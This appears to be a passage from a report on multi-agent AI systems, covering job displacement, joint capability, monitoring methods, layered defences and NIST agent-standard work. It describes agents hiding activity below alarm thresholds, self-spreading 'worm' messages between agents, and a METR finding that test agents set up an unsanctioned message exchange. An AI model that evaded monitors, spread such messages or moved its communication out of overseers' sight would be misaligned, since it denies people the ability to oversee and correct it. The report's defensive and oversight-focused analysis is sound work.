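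The competence to displace people doesn't have to come from a single model. An insurer that replaces a claims clerk cares about the cost and quality of the finished claim, whether one agent or ten produced it. Displacement also doesn't require patchwork AGI, where a network of systems can together do everything. Separate systems for insurance claims, translation and tutoring could each displace people without exchanging messages.

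Easy coordination among moderately able agents could supply part of this competence. It would help most with tasks that need several organisations' data or permission, or that divide into separate parts. But there is little evidence that it could supply the breadth the scenario needs. In the scaling study, using teams improved results a great deal on some tasks and worsened them on others, with no gain on average. Better models are more likely to provide ability across almost all functions.

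### Reliability, law and willingness to delegate

One objection is that agents can be capable of doing a job without displacing the people who do it. To displace them, agents also have to be reliable, someone has to be legally answerable for the agents' mistakes, and people have to be willing to hand over the work.

Suppose a clerk processes a claim for $20 and makes a mistake 2% of the time. If each mistake costs $500, the average claim costs $30. Agents that cost $5 per claim, including coordination, are cheaper than the clerk only if they get fewer than 5% of claims wrong. Cutting their cost to $1 raises that limit only to 5.8%, so cheaper coordination barely helps where mistakes are expensive. If a mistake costs $50 instead, the $5 agents are cheaper even if they get 30% of claims wrong. Agents are therefore likely to displace workers first in jobs where mistakes cost little.

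Chan and colleagues agree that unreliable agents, weak oversight and a lack of recourse could slow adoption. An AI agent is not a legal entity, so a customer it harms needs a person or company to hold responsible. They add that these barriers may matter less to criminals, who don't need their victims' trust.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken such resistance. Companies that insist on strict human oversight may lose business to those that don't. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI. If people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer will train for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

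A law that requires a person to make certain decisions protects human influence only if the person really decides. A minister who signs whatever an AI system drafts loses most of that influence, though the legal authority remains. The legal part of the objection is therefore weaker for government than it first appears.

Chan and colleagues expect people to deal more readily with an agent if they can trace it to a legal person or undo its actions. Infrastructure that makes agents safer could therefore also speed up the replacement of human workers. Chan and colleagues deliberately leave out diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment, so their proposals are better suited to addressing harmful actions by agents than gradual disempowerment.

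### What tests of single models miss

In the ten-step chain, better hand-offs alone more than doubled the chance of a good report. Each agent still succeeded at its own step just as often, so testing the agents separately would have given the same results before and after. In Puelma Touzel's threshold model, better routing alone can make lasting roles appear. Access also matters, since the same models in the business-software tests succeeded about twice as often through a terminal as through ready-made MCP servers.

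A developer's test can therefore be accurate when a model is released and out of date a few months later, because somebody has published a better orchestrator or a useful new connection. Developers usually retest when the model changes, but if joint ability is part of the risk, they also need to do so when the infrastructure changes.

No developer can test every combination of AI systems. Twenty models can form 1,140 teams of three, before counting the tools they could use or the ways they could be organised, and the models may belong to competing companies. A more practical test would be to give a model the best available tools, orchestrator and partner agents, then compare its results with what it achieves alone on the same budget. The difference would be an estimate of how much the connections add.

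Tests of single models are still useful, because if one model can do something dangerous alone, nobody needs a network to do it. The results also give a rough minimum, though not a maximum, for what a well-organised group can do, since the group can always hand the whole task to that model.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring society instead of individual models. Their proposed metrics include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. These metrics would capture the combined effect of many systems, regardless of what connected them. For example, agents' known spending through x402 is still very small. The metrics would mostly detect displacement that had already begun, so they complement tests of ability but can't replace them.

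### Signs of growing joint ability

Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for several signs of patchwork AGI:

- the hardest tasks that the most capable groups of agents can complete
- how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability
- sudden jumps in problem-solving, especially alongside growing resources and closer coordination
- stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information, which could be forming an "intelligence core"

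The last sign is the easiest to misread. On a map of interactions, the x402 wallets that passed one operator's money in a circle would look like an unusually close group, but their payments were not evidence of any ability. A network's structure is informative only alongside evidence about the tasks its agents complete.

Agents are also hard to count, because an operator can delete them, copy them or have them create others. Tomašev and colleagues warn that capable agents may keep their activity just below a known alarm threshold, and they recommend keeping some thresholds secret, as financial auditors do. If joint ability grows smoothly, there may be no single point at which it appears, so a monitor would have to follow trends.

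Puelma Touzel proposes a more precise method for detecting roles before they last. A monitor measures how much the agents' records of their past actions differ across the population in each kind of situation. Random influences always create some differences. Feedback amplifies them, and it amplifies them more as the population approaches the threshold:

v = v₀ / (1 − Λ)

Here v is the measured variance of the records, v₀ is the variance that noise alone would produce, and Λ is the four-factor product that must exceed 1 for roles to last. The monitor measures v and works backwards:

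| Measured variance, if noise alone gives 1 | Inferred Λ | Increase in Λ needed for lasting roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.2 | Fivefold |
| 2 | 0.5 | Twofold |
| 5 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.95 | About 5% |

Doing this for each kind of situation shows which roles will appear first and whether many will appear together. Counting the roles that already exist can't show this, because many new roles may appear suddenly after a long period with few or none.

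The method is least precise for roles that are still far from the threshold. Puelma Touzel compares two simulated populations in which one role appears at the same point and a long quiet period follows. The remaining roles then appear at a gain of 13 in one population and 104 in the other. Before they do, the relevant variances differ by only 7%, so the monitor needs records from many agents to tell the populations apart. Another method measures how slowly fluctuations fade, but it needs observations over a long period and fails if the platform changes too quickly.

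Either way, the monitor needs access that normally only the platform's operator has. Making the system easier to monitor would also burden the operator, while others would suffer much of the harm if a transition went unnoticed. The method predicts stable roles, and those roles might or might not make agents more competent or more dangerous.

Neither paper reports a trial on deployed agents. Puelma Touzel tests his method in simulations, and Tomašev and colleagues say many of their measures still need to be developed. A platform that keeps records of its agents' actions could try both methods on those records to see whether the signs appeared before the agents began completing harder tasks together.

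### Infrastructure as a weakness and a lever

Shared infrastructure can spread one fault very widely. Suppose 1,000 companies each write their own connector, and each connector has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. About ten companies will be exposed. If all 1,000 use the same connector, with the same 1% chance of a flaw, there is a 99% chance that no company is exposed and a 1% chance that every company is. The average number exposed is still ten, but a flaw in the shared connector would expose about a hundred times as many companies as we would expect with separate connectors. But a single repair can then protect everyone who installs it.

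Messages between agents can also spread harm. Chan and colleagues describe "worms", hostile messages that make an agent pass them on to other agents. They propose separate channels for agents, so that a travel website could suspend its agent traffic during an attack while people kept booking flights.

People can use the same connections to identify agents, keep records and impose limits. An agent ID, for example, could link a group of sub-agents to the agent that created them, even if each did only a harmless-looking part of a harmful task. An oversight layer could hold an unusual payment until a person approves it. Agents could report incidents that the company behind another agent would never see, and a rollback system could reverse some of the damage.

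Some of these measures depend on wide adoption. An ID, for example, is useful only if other parties recognise it, but a company can benefit from an oversight layer or a rollback system even if no one else has one. Rollbacks can also make developers less careful, because the burden of undoing a mistake may fall on someone else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature than other agent infrastructure.

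Agents can also bypass a channel built for them. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents had difficulty with websites designed for people, and that it might be important to encourage separate channels for agents before they got better at using those sites. By 2026, agents using ordinary browsers were completing most of the tasks in the business-software tests, so that opportunity may have mostly passed. METR found in August 2026 that agents in a test had set up an unsanctioned message exchange, which shows that governing official protocols does not cover every channel.

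Investigators may be able to trace some agents that never registered. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting a distinctive marker, called a canary, in material an agent reads. The vendor running the agent can then search its records for the marker. Simple word-based markers worked almost perfectly on real agents whose owners weren't trying to hide, and markers based on meaning remained detectable when an adversary rephrased the text. Tracing an agent that someone runs on their own computer would be harder because no vendor would have its records.

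### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues combine many such measures into a defence with four layers. They don't expect any single measure to be enough.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limit what groups of agents can do | Controlled connections to the outside world, deposits, automatic pauses |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable off switch, a sandbox for each agent |
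| Monitoring and oversight | Find and investigate what the rules fail to prevent | Risk indicators, simulated attacks, trained human overseers |
| Regulation | Provide outside authority and accountability | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

Under this scheme, the agent that analyses Acme's debt would register as a data analyst and could use only the databases that role requires. Before taking on important work, it would pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it negligent. If it suddenly began making thousands of transactions, a "circuit breaker" could slow it down or raise its costs. In an emergency, the market could pause all non-essential activity.

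An off switch also has to stop delegated work. Stopping the report agent wouldn't stop an analysis it had already delegated to another company, and under A2A the agent can only request cancellation. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every task that one agent passes to another.

The first layer conflicts most with how agents already work. It would let agents reach the open internet and real financial systems only through approved connections, and people would check important outputs. But agents already browse the web and spend real money, and people couldn't check every action in a busy market. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careless competitors might drive out careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more.

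However, certificates can fail badly. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that often certified websites' privacy policies without doing any checks. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

The layers are much stronger together only if they fail in different ways. If each of the four misses 10% of harmful actions and their failures are independent, one harmful action in 10,000 gets past them all. If every layer misses the same 5% of harmful actions, about 500 in 10,000 get through. This could happen if the overseer, the monitor and the certifier all relied on the same model. Using different models and some checks without AI would make shared failures less likely.

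Central controls are also a target. A company, a government or the agents themselves could capture the system that issues identities and stops agents, then disable it or use it against others. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the conflict between effective enforcement and decentralised control but don't resolve it.

Existing products contain only parts of the defence. Kang and Diponegoro note that Amazon's commercial registry for agents includes authorisation and audit logs, but no trust scores or records of agents' behaviour.

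### Official work on agent standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: supporting industry-led standards, encouraging open-source protocols, and advancing research on agents' security and identity. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* predicts that the guidelines will be voluntary, though they could still become standard practice.

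Identity has received much of the attention so far. NIST's cybersecurity centre asked for comments by 2 April on a project to apply identity and authorisation standards to agents. The centre intends to produce a practical guide based on commercially available technology, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*. On NIST's blog, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in August, and in October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for designing one.

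Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). In December, Parnes criticised NIST's safety guidance for leaving the victims of rogue agents exposed (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, 2026).

NIST's initiative could make agents easier to trace and control, but it also aims to make companies confident enough to use more of them. Its three aims don't include measuring what connected agents can do together. If the initiative succeeds, such measurements will become more important because more agents will be able to work together.
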